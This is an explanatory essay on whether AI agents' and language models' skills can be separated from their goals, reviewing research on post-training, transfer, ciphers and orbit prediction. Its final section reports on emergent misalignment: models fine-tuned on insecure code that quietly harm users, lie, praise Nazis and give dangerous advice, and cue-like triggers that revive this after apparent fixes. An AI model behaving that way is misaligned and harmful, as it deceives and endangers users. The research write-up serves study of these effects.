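The word "retargetable" also has a formal meaning, which Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli introduced in 2022. A decision-making process with adjustable parameters, such as rewards, is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its parameters lead it to the first set, they could be rearranged to lead it to the second. Suppose a robot always goes to the room with the highest reward, and there is one room on its left and two on its right. If the left room has the highest reward, swapping that reward with one on the right sends the robot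 right. Two thirds of the possible arrangements of three different rewards send it right, because there are more rooms there. The definition doesn't limit how much work it takes to change the outcome, so a training procedure that builds a new agent from scratch for every reward can qualify, even if nobody can redirect any of the agents it produces.

The practical question is how much of an existing agent people can keep, and the agents in these experiments differed widely:

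| Agent | Goals in training | New goal | What the change required |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | A coin in one fixed place | The same coin, elsewhere | Some retraining |
| Cheese maze | Cheese anywhere in one corner | Another place in the maze | Editing one number, with mixed success |
| XLand, simple games | A huge range of stated goals | Another goal of the same kind | Stating it |
| XLand, hand-made games | The same range | Less familiar challenges | Often half an hour of training |

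The agents with more varied training were easier to redirect, but the table alone does not prove that variety was the reason. XLand's agent was also much larger and trained for far longer, and its mid-episode test used new goals made from familiar relations. The CoinRun and cheese experiments are better evidence because Langosco and colleagues kept the game and network type the same and varied only where the reward could be. More variety made the agents more likely to pursue the coin or the cheese wherever it was.

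All these changes of goal were fairly small. Moving the cheese changed only the agent's destination, and even the hand-made XLand games required the agent to bring about some arrangement of objects and players. None of the agents faced a change as large as MYCIN's from advising physicians to teaching students, which required knowledge that the original goal had not.

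## Language models given new goals after pretraining

A language model's goal changes more than that of any of those game-playing agents. It is pretrained only to predict the next piece of text, yet people then use it to answer questions, write software and plan journeys. Preparing it for these tasks takes far less training than pretraining did, so language models look like the strongest evidence yet that skill can be separated from goals.

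The variety of the training text is probably part of the explanation. The text records people pursuing almost every kind of goal, and a model predicts it better if it has some of the writers' knowledge. Knowledge of which steps of a proof are valid helps a model predict the next line, and also helps it write, check or explain proofs. XLand's designers had to generate hundreds of thousands of games to get similar variety, while developers of language models get it from existing text.

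### How little training is enough

The best-known early measurement is *LIMA* (2023), by Chunting Zhou and colleagues. They took a 65-billion-parameter model that Meta had pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and trained it further on 1,000 examples of good answers, about 750,000 tokens. That is roughly one token for every two million in pretraining, although the model went through the examples 15 times. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of comparisons. The examples contained no conversations, and adding 30 conversations raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

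Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it what style and format to use. In *LIMO* (2025), Yixin Ye and colleagues found that a small amount of later training could improve mathematical reasoning, which had seemed likely to need much more training than style and format. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800 worked solutions. The model solved about one in six problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, before this training and more than half afterwards.

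The number of examples understates the work involved. Ye and colleagues chose their problems from a very large pool, and stronger models had written many of the solutions. Their starting model had already been through post-training. As with the task environments for GPS, much of the work went into preparing what the system received.

Another way to measure "little" is by how much of the model has to change. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights (the adjustable numbers) in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. After this edit to roughly 130,000 weights, the model's score on 500 competition problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

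The edit helped because it made the model less likely to repeat itself until it ran out of space, which happened on 93% of the problems before the edit and 33.1% after. With its long-form reasoning switched off, the unedited model already scored between 44% and 52%. Edits to another small model, which rarely got stuck in loops, raised its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. A tiny edit let the first model use a skill it already had, but such edits barely helped the second model, which lacked the skill.

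### Drawing out a skill or building one

Such results could mean that post-training elicits skill the model already has, or that it builds new skill. In the first case, a pretrained model may be able to solve an equation but seldom do so, because it has learned to continue text in any likely way, and plenty of text contains mistakes or is incomplete.

A skill that a model had before post-training cannot depend on the goal its developers chose for post-training. That goal may have shaped a skill the model learned during post-training, although the skill could still be useful for other goals.

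Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two readings. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

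Suppose a test has ten problems, and the original model has a 2% chance of solving each one per attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. The expected scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 46 | 60.5% | 60% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 60% |

The trained model is far better at solving problems on the first attempt. But the original model can solve problems that the trained one no longer can, and it overtakes the trained model at 46 attempts.

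Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, the largest original model scored about nine points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. During one training run, the score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256 attempts.

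A model given 256 attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's rare successes on 25 hard problems. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests. The researchers also report that the original model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions itself, but that evidence comes from only two problems.

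Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, instead raised the score at every number of attempts, so it seems to have added skill that the original model lacked. This complicates the usual interpretation of LIMO, since many of its 800 solutions came from stronger models.

Pass@k is also a generous measure of what a model can do, because somebody has to recognise the one correct attempt among 256. That is easy with an answer key, but a person who needs the answer doesn't have one. Competence depends on efficiency as well as success, so a model that needs one attempt is more competent than one that needs 46, even if both contain the same knowledge.

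### Longer training runs

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond its starting point. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that it can. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, they saw the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found.

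*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the same position on curriculum training, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones.

The models in this debate are also small by current standards. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks, so the model cannot have copied the proof from its training text. This doesn't show how much of the ability came from pretraining, but it makes it harder to believe that post-training only teaches style.

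The two readings probably apply to different amounts and kinds of training. A short run of reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills reliable, while a long run on varied problems, or distillation from a stronger model, can add new ones. Neither finding shows that these skills can be used for only one goal. To test that, researchers have to train a model on one kind of work and evaluate it on another.

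### From office work to software

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. They then tested it on SWE-Bench Pro, in which a model must fix problems in real software projects.

The office tasks were long. In a typical one, the model reviews a company's software subscriptions and recommends which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. It has to find the contracts, work out the notice periods, collect figures on who uses what, and identify a rarely used tool that supports something important. A program then checks the resulting files and records against a list of criteria.

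Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, because on its own it rarely completed enough of a task to learn from the result. It then practised on all 363 tasks by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at a time and a reward equal to the share of criteria it met. The table shows how often it succeeded at the first attempt:

| Test | Before | After |
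|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was 5.8 points. To find out what had changed, Ritchie and colleagues examined all 103 tasks that only the trained model had solved, 77 of them from SWE-Bench Pro. Both models had worked on each task with the same instructions and tools. Claude Opus 4.8 identified where each failed run first went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the records before using any case as an example. They sorted the differences into four abilities: choosing the right immediate goal, keeping track of relevant information, holding on to the larger requirements, and checking the work.

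In one software task, for example, the original model wrote correct code, then changed it to satisfy an outdated test, while the trained model kept the correct version. The original model made a similar mistake in an office task about planning a student's courses. It noted that one course was at the wrong level, then chose it anyway while fixing an overloaded semester.

Some of the differences also appear in the full set of 731 software tasks. The trained model ran formal tests in 73.3% of its runs, compared with 37.5% before training. Its solutions added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416, and a smaller share of what it read was material it had already seen.

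The 103 cases do not include tasks that the original model solved but the trained model failed. The share of software repair tasks solved rose from 20.5% to 26.3% of 731, a net gain of about 42. If the trained model solved 77 new tasks, it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. The counts may not all come from the same runs, because the study also lists 12 newly solved office tasks, while a score of 27.5% on 40 office tasks means only 11 were solved. Even so, a split of 77 to 35 would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good at repairing software.

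The cause of the gain is less clear. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they trained one model once, did not compare office tasks with an equal amount of software training, and did not test which features of the tasks mattered. The study also compares only the original model with the final one, so it does not show whether the habit of running tests, for instance, came from copying Kimi K2.6 in the imitation stage or from practice at office work. All four researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so benefits if such data proves useful beyond the subject it covers.

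The figure of 363 tasks also understates the amount of training. Successful runs were usually 80,000 to 100,000 tokens long, so 3,000 of them would come to at least 240 million tokens, more than 300 times the size of LIMA's training set.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the training made the model better at using what it had learned in pretraining, since office tasks are unlikely to have taught it how particular software projects work. If they are right, the improvement resembles NEOMYCIN's diagnostic strategy, which could be transferred from meningitis to metal castings because it contained nothing specific to either. But in both cases, the domain changed more than the kind of goal did. NEOMYCIN's strategy was still used for diagnosis, and office work and software repair have much the same goal, which is to get a set of files into a required state without breaking anything else.

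### Training that cost other skills

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that narrow training can also do a lot of damage. They trained copies of one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Some copies learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and another learned by reinforcement learning from whether its own final answers were right. Each figure below is an average of four tests:

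| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitating long solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

Imitation nearly doubled the score in mathematics but cut the score on the last group by more than half. That group includes following instructions and answering questions in conversation. The model's accuracy at following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Its improvement at other reasoning came almost entirely from one planning test, where its score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%, while its programming got worse. A copy of the model that imitated shorter solutions also scored lower on the last group, at 29.0.

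The model may have kept some of the skill it seemed to lose. On a test of detecting made-up information in text, the first imitating model scored 2.3%, far worse than random yes-or-no answers would. It had probably stopped answering in the required form, which is easier to fix than lost knowledge. Narrow training can also change a model's behavior in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment, but these tests measured only skill.

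Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in more than 20 models that other developers had trained for reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept or improved their other skills more consistently than the ones trained by imitation. But these models also differed in many other ways, so the experiment with a single starting model is better evidence.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts and makes some of them more common, so little else needs to change. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that it mostly favours solutions the model could already reach. Imitation instead trains the model to write more like another model. Huan and colleagues measured how far each method shifted the model's internal activity and found that reinforcement learning shifted it least. But the size of the shift cannot be the whole explanation, because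 on the last group of tasks the shifts were almost the same, at 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for imitating long solutions, while the scores were 53.2 and 21.1.

Ritchie and colleagues' model also began with imitation, and it improved on all four of their tests. But those tests all involved using tools, unlike the conversational tasks on which Huan and colleagues' model lost most. A model can improve in one distant domain and get worse in another, and researchers will miss losses in domains they don't test.

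### Controlling a robot

General-purpose models have recently become fairly good at controlling a simulated robot, a job that looks very unlike predicting text. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each of the ten tasks had a goal that fits in a sentence, such as playing a melody on a toy piano or watering all the plants.

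For each task, a model had five practice episodes, during which it could write notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the files it had written in practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Astra never failed at playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a destination. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Working out which key to press or which bead to move is close to what these models already do well, but handling plates and clothes is not, and stating the goal clearly did not help them do it.

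The setup included two kinds of help, the first of which was practice. The notes and code from five episodes at the piano are specific to that task and probably of little use for watering plants, so goal-specific knowledge still mattered. But it had become easy to produce. The model wrote the notes and code itself, much as DENDRAL's Planning Rule Generator turned a general theory into rules for one family of compounds.

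The second was the link between the model and the robot's body. In tests on earlier models, Anthropic found that success depended heavily on this link. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, and did much better when they supervised an already trained controller. A walking controller counts as domain knowledge because it is useful for every destination. But it still supplies skill that the model would otherwise need, so the model's score partly depends on the controls it was given.

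General language models now compete with systems built specifically to control robots. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, which evaluates robot-control systems, ranks them across many benchmarks and puts language models first and second, ahead of every specialized system. It adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved and that the smartest systems cost the most to run.

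DENDRAL's builders found that rules for one chemical family greatly outperformed their general methods, which had little knowledge to guide them. A language model has an enormous amount of knowledge, so the robot results, in which a general model beat specialists, are compatible with the view that competence needs a great deal of it. But they count against the further claim that builders have to gather that knowledge with the particular goal in mind.

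### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning, and has to discover both by trying things. GPS could not start on a problem until a person supplied the goal, the operators and a suitable way of describing the situation. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to work out nearly all of this.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on these games in one setup and 70.3% in another, according to the benchmark's organisers, ARC Prize (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The weights were the same in both setups, so the setup accounts for almost 30 points.

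ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference in its discussion of Astra's predecessor. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses it when it gets too long. The predecessor scored 62.7% with the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000. With the adapted setup, it did not have to redo earlier work, and it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

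The effect appears in more than one model. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the same two settings had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the standard setup, but Sol completed all six levels with its reasoning preserved. Memory can even make up for a lack of deliberation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard setup.

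None of this help is specific to a goal. The adapted setup contains no information about the games, and a better memory would be just as useful for repairing software or planning a journey. The 30-point gap therefore matters much less to the question of whether skill depends on the goal than it first appears to. The help is specific to a company's models, however, so ARC Prize has a good reason to report both scores, because a comparison between models is only fair if they have the same kind of memory.

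The models could also have had help earlier, in training. Developers can train their models on similar puzzle games, and a test score cannot show how much of this they did. Some entrants certainly prepared for this benchmark specifically. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a team called Tufa Labs won a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using a program that runs without an internet connection. Its score is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's in the standard setup, although the conditions were different. The team entered a system for this contest, whereas people also use Astra for many other tasks.

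The model's method is more informative than its score. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Amarel had to find a good description of the missionaries and cannibals problem himself and left open how a program might do so, whereas GPT-6 Astra found usable descriptions of games it had never been told how to play.

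A game's player eventually learns what the goal was, because reaching it leads to the next level. Ordinary work rarely gives a signal this clear. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often has great difficulty working out what its user wanted. A user can give a language model a new goal in one sentence, but the model may still pursue something other than what the user meant.

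## What a language model keeps from its training goals

Experiments show that skill and goals do not separate cleanly in language models. A model trained to predict text can be worse at rare tasks than at common ones of the same difficulty, and changing one of its goals can change others. The experiments on ciphers and planetary orbits test competence by asking the same network different questions, while those on emergent misalignment change one goal and look for changes in the rest.

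### A cipher that should be equally easy every time

In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". To decode the message, the reader moves each letter back by the same number of places. This procedure works for all 25 possible shifts, so a person who can undo a shift of 3 can also undo a shift of 2.

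*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 could decode sentences whose letters had been shifted along the alphabet by some distances but not others. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it, and the "embers" are the marks this training leaves on other tasks. The researchers told the model which shift to undo and gave it a worked example. It decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded about half with a shift of 13, and less than 3% with any of the others.

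The three shifts GPT-4 could handle are the most common in web text. Writers use a shift of 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. When GPT-4 failed, it often produced a fluent sentence that had little to do with the message. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

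Other pairs of tasks showed similar gaps:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a word from a list of words | from their first letters: 76% | from their second letters: 3% |
| Calculating with a given number | multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
| Sorting words | alphabetical order: 80% | reverse alphabetical order: 32% |

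GPT-4 scored 82% at sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, and web text mentions the two orders about equally often. These results suggest that reverse order is not harder in itself.

The answer mattered as well as the task. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences, but only 13% of sentences in which the researchers had substituted unlikely words and shuffled the order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

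P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the message under the cipher, and the second is how likely the answer's text is on its own. Only one answer fits a shift cipher exactly, so the second factor should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly treats several answers as possible. If the right answer fits three times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is ten times as likely on its own, the model gives the wrong one a higher probability.

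Changing the cipher's shift changes the goal only slightly and stays within one domain, but GPT-4 lost nearly all its competence. By that test, its skill was more like the table of turns to the station than the street map. The cause was the prediction goal, which rewards a skill in proportion to how often it helps predict the training text. A model gains very little from learning to undo a shift of 2 if almost nobody writes in it. However, the researchers asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, and they claimed only that rare tasks are harder for such models, not impossible.

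### From toy ciphers to Napoleon's

These figures for GPT-4 are out of date. The same group later tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 made words from second letters 99.9% of the time and from first letters 100% of the time. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones.

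The earlier pattern reappeared when the tasks were difficult enough. o1 was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote much longer reasoning to undo a shift of 12 than a shift of 13, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. Some of the gap therefore appeared as longer reasoning instead of lower accuracy, as it had for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the renamed planning problems.

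By autumn 2026, people were using general models to break real historical codes. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September. Church gave the model a single blurry scan from a 1969 journal, and it both transcribed the marks and broke the code, a far harder task than undoing a shift of 12. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) points out that different specialists usually do these two jobs. Nobody had ever fully read the letter, so the model cannot have found the answer in its training text.

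These successes do not show that models have lost their preference for likely text, because a real letter is likely text. Codebreakers look for a reading that makes sense, and a strong expectation of what an officer would write to a general helps them find it. The tendency that led GPT-4 to invent an apocalypse therefore helps here. News stories also tend to report solved codes and leave out failed attempts. Giving current models codes that hide shuffled words would better test whether this preference still causes errors.

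### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

The cipher results raise the more general question of whether a network that learns to predict very well gains knowledge it can use for something else. The history of astronomy provides a test. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, which can also be used to calculate other things, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet.

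In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the motion of planets and checked whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation. The network was a transformer, the type used in language models, with 109 million parameters. It was trained on simulations of 10 million solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had stayed still.

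The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test, they trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions.

Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the researchers gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times. The examples were therefore enough for a system that had the relevant facts in a usable form.

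#### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. A system's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when it has few examples. The probe has three steps:

1. Make up many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the true state of the domain.
2. Train a separate copy of the network on each task.
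3. Compare the copies' answers for new inputs. Inputs with the same state should get the same answer, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.

In the board game Othello, for example, the state is the position on the board, and players can reach the same position through different orders of moves. A made-up task might randomly label each position 0 or 1. A network that relies on the position should give the same label to any two orders of moves that lead to it.

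Networks trained to predict Othello moves chose a legal move more than 99% of the time but did poorly on the probe. They tended to treat different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. A network can choose a legal move without telling such boards apart, so training put little pressure on the networks to preserve the other differences. MuZero's model can drop information for the same reason.

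However, the same study also showed that learning to predict moves gave the networks a good deal of knowledge that was useful for another goal, even though it fell short of an accurate picture of the board. The researchers retrained the networks to answer new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces on it. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves answered this question correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

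#### Was the network too small, or the data wrong?

One objection is that Newton's formula requires a planet's mass, which no network could work out from the planet's path alone because the mass hardly affects the path. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two correct forces from each test system in the further training, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the formula they recovered from it was still wrong, with a force that fell exponentially with distance.

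Another objection is that the network was small by modern standards and was trained only on orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the format of the data more than its quantity. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. After 20 billion tokens of training, its map of space was still rough, and no system can apply a law about distance if it cannot measure distance. In smaller experiments, more data improved the map with diminishing returns, and using fewer symbols helped much more.

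Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make it robust to its own small errors. What it learned depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, a simple statistical probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's internal activity almost perfectly, but the forces less accurately. With only two, the probe read the forces more accurately than the dimensions.

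So a transformer can learn to represent forces. But to get this result, the researchers relied on already knowing that, under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to determine the next. Their choice resembles how people picked a representation for GPS to suit the problem. The network that saw 100 positions also made better predictions, so training for accurate prediction favours Kepler's approach over Newton's. Liu and colleagues did not retrain their networks to answer a new question, as the original test did. Every orbit in their data also had the same sun, so the masses never mattered.

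The orbit study does not contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues, because the study's network had only one goal and one kind of data. A language model's training text is far more varied, so the study's result does not directly apply to language models.

Vafa and colleagues tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path and ten correct force values, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training text must have included Newton's law many times. Like the people in VanLehn's review of puzzle experiments, the models may have had the relevant knowledge without recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

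### Training on bad code that changed more than code

The third body of evidence comes from changing what a model is trained to do in one narrow area. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it a little further on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model wrote insecure code, but also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

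The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that the original researchers had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. One contained secure code. In the other, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither dataset produced the effect in the original tests. The teaching dataset shows that learning to write flawed code is not enough to cause it. The effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant, which was helping a teacher in this dataset but quietly harming its user in the original one.

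Goal misgeneralization comes from training that leaves the intended goal ambiguous, but here the extra training changed behaviour in areas it did not cover.

#### Did the model keep its skills?

The model's general skills seem largely to have survived, though the evidence is limited. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, cite another group's model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers were coherent, but coherence is a low standard. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that common tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability, since a model may give bad medical advice because it has become worse at medicine.

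The change can also be reversed quickly, which is stronger support. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%. So few examples could hardly have restored a broad range of lost skills. More likely, the model still had the skills and had been using them differently.

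If so, emergent misalignment shows that one goal is connected to another, not that competence depends on a particular goal. A developer can change what a capable model does without rebuilding its abilities, but may change more of its goals than intended.

#### Why would one goal affect the others?

Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters, or personas, while it was learning to predict text. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more likely to write such code, and one way it can do this is by strengthening a persona that would write it. The persona's other habits then also show up in the model's answers to other kinds of questions.

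To test this, they broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into many features and looked for those that became more active after the harmful training. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. This feature helps cause the bad behaviour, since adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the behaviour.

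*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers in a well-behaved model to as much as 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. On this account, the connection between insecure code and bad medical advice comes from pretraining, so the prediction goal affected the model's later goals.

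Schreiber and Goldstein suggest instead that the harmful training weakens the good behaviour learned in earlier training. In their experiments, the models that behaved best at the start deteriorated most. But Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so losing the effects of that training cannot be the whole explanation. The two accounts are also compatible, since strengthening a villainous character could produce the same answers as weakening the assistant character.

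#### How general the effect is

Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, each of which caused more misalignment than insecure code did. They also produced it by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers.

The effect is far from universal with insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters and compared how each behaved after training on insecure code and after training on secure code. Only two showed the effect in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. But that size is not strictly necessary, since the model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time had only 14 billion parameters, and the training data probably matter as much as size.

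In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models usually learned to write insecure code well before they became generally misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced general misalignment, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping training early and still kept at least 90% of the new coding behaviour. So a narrow change in behaviour can stay narrow for a while, at least by the tests they used.

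In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had less success separating the two. They tried different training schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They could use the model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict which questions would later draw bad answers, which again suggests that the connections already existed.

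#### Remedies that hide the problem

A little good data can reverse the effect, and Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing good data into the training from the start also prevents it on ordinary questions. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked for the answers as a piece of Python text, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%.

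They obtained a similar result by training GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes in which the fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. The model's answers were harmless when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. Training a model on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code did not remove the misalignment either, since prompts that resembled code could still bring it back. Wang and colleagues' quick cure may have the same weakness, because they did not report testing it with such cues.

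In another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, developers add a line such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the harmful training examples and leave it out after training. Because the line already prompts the bad behaviour, training does less to change how the model behaves without it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports much less misalignment in three settings, although the models kept the narrow habit they had been trained on. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed the benefit on ordinary questions but found that the line, and even harmless instructions of a similar form, could trigger misaligned answers.

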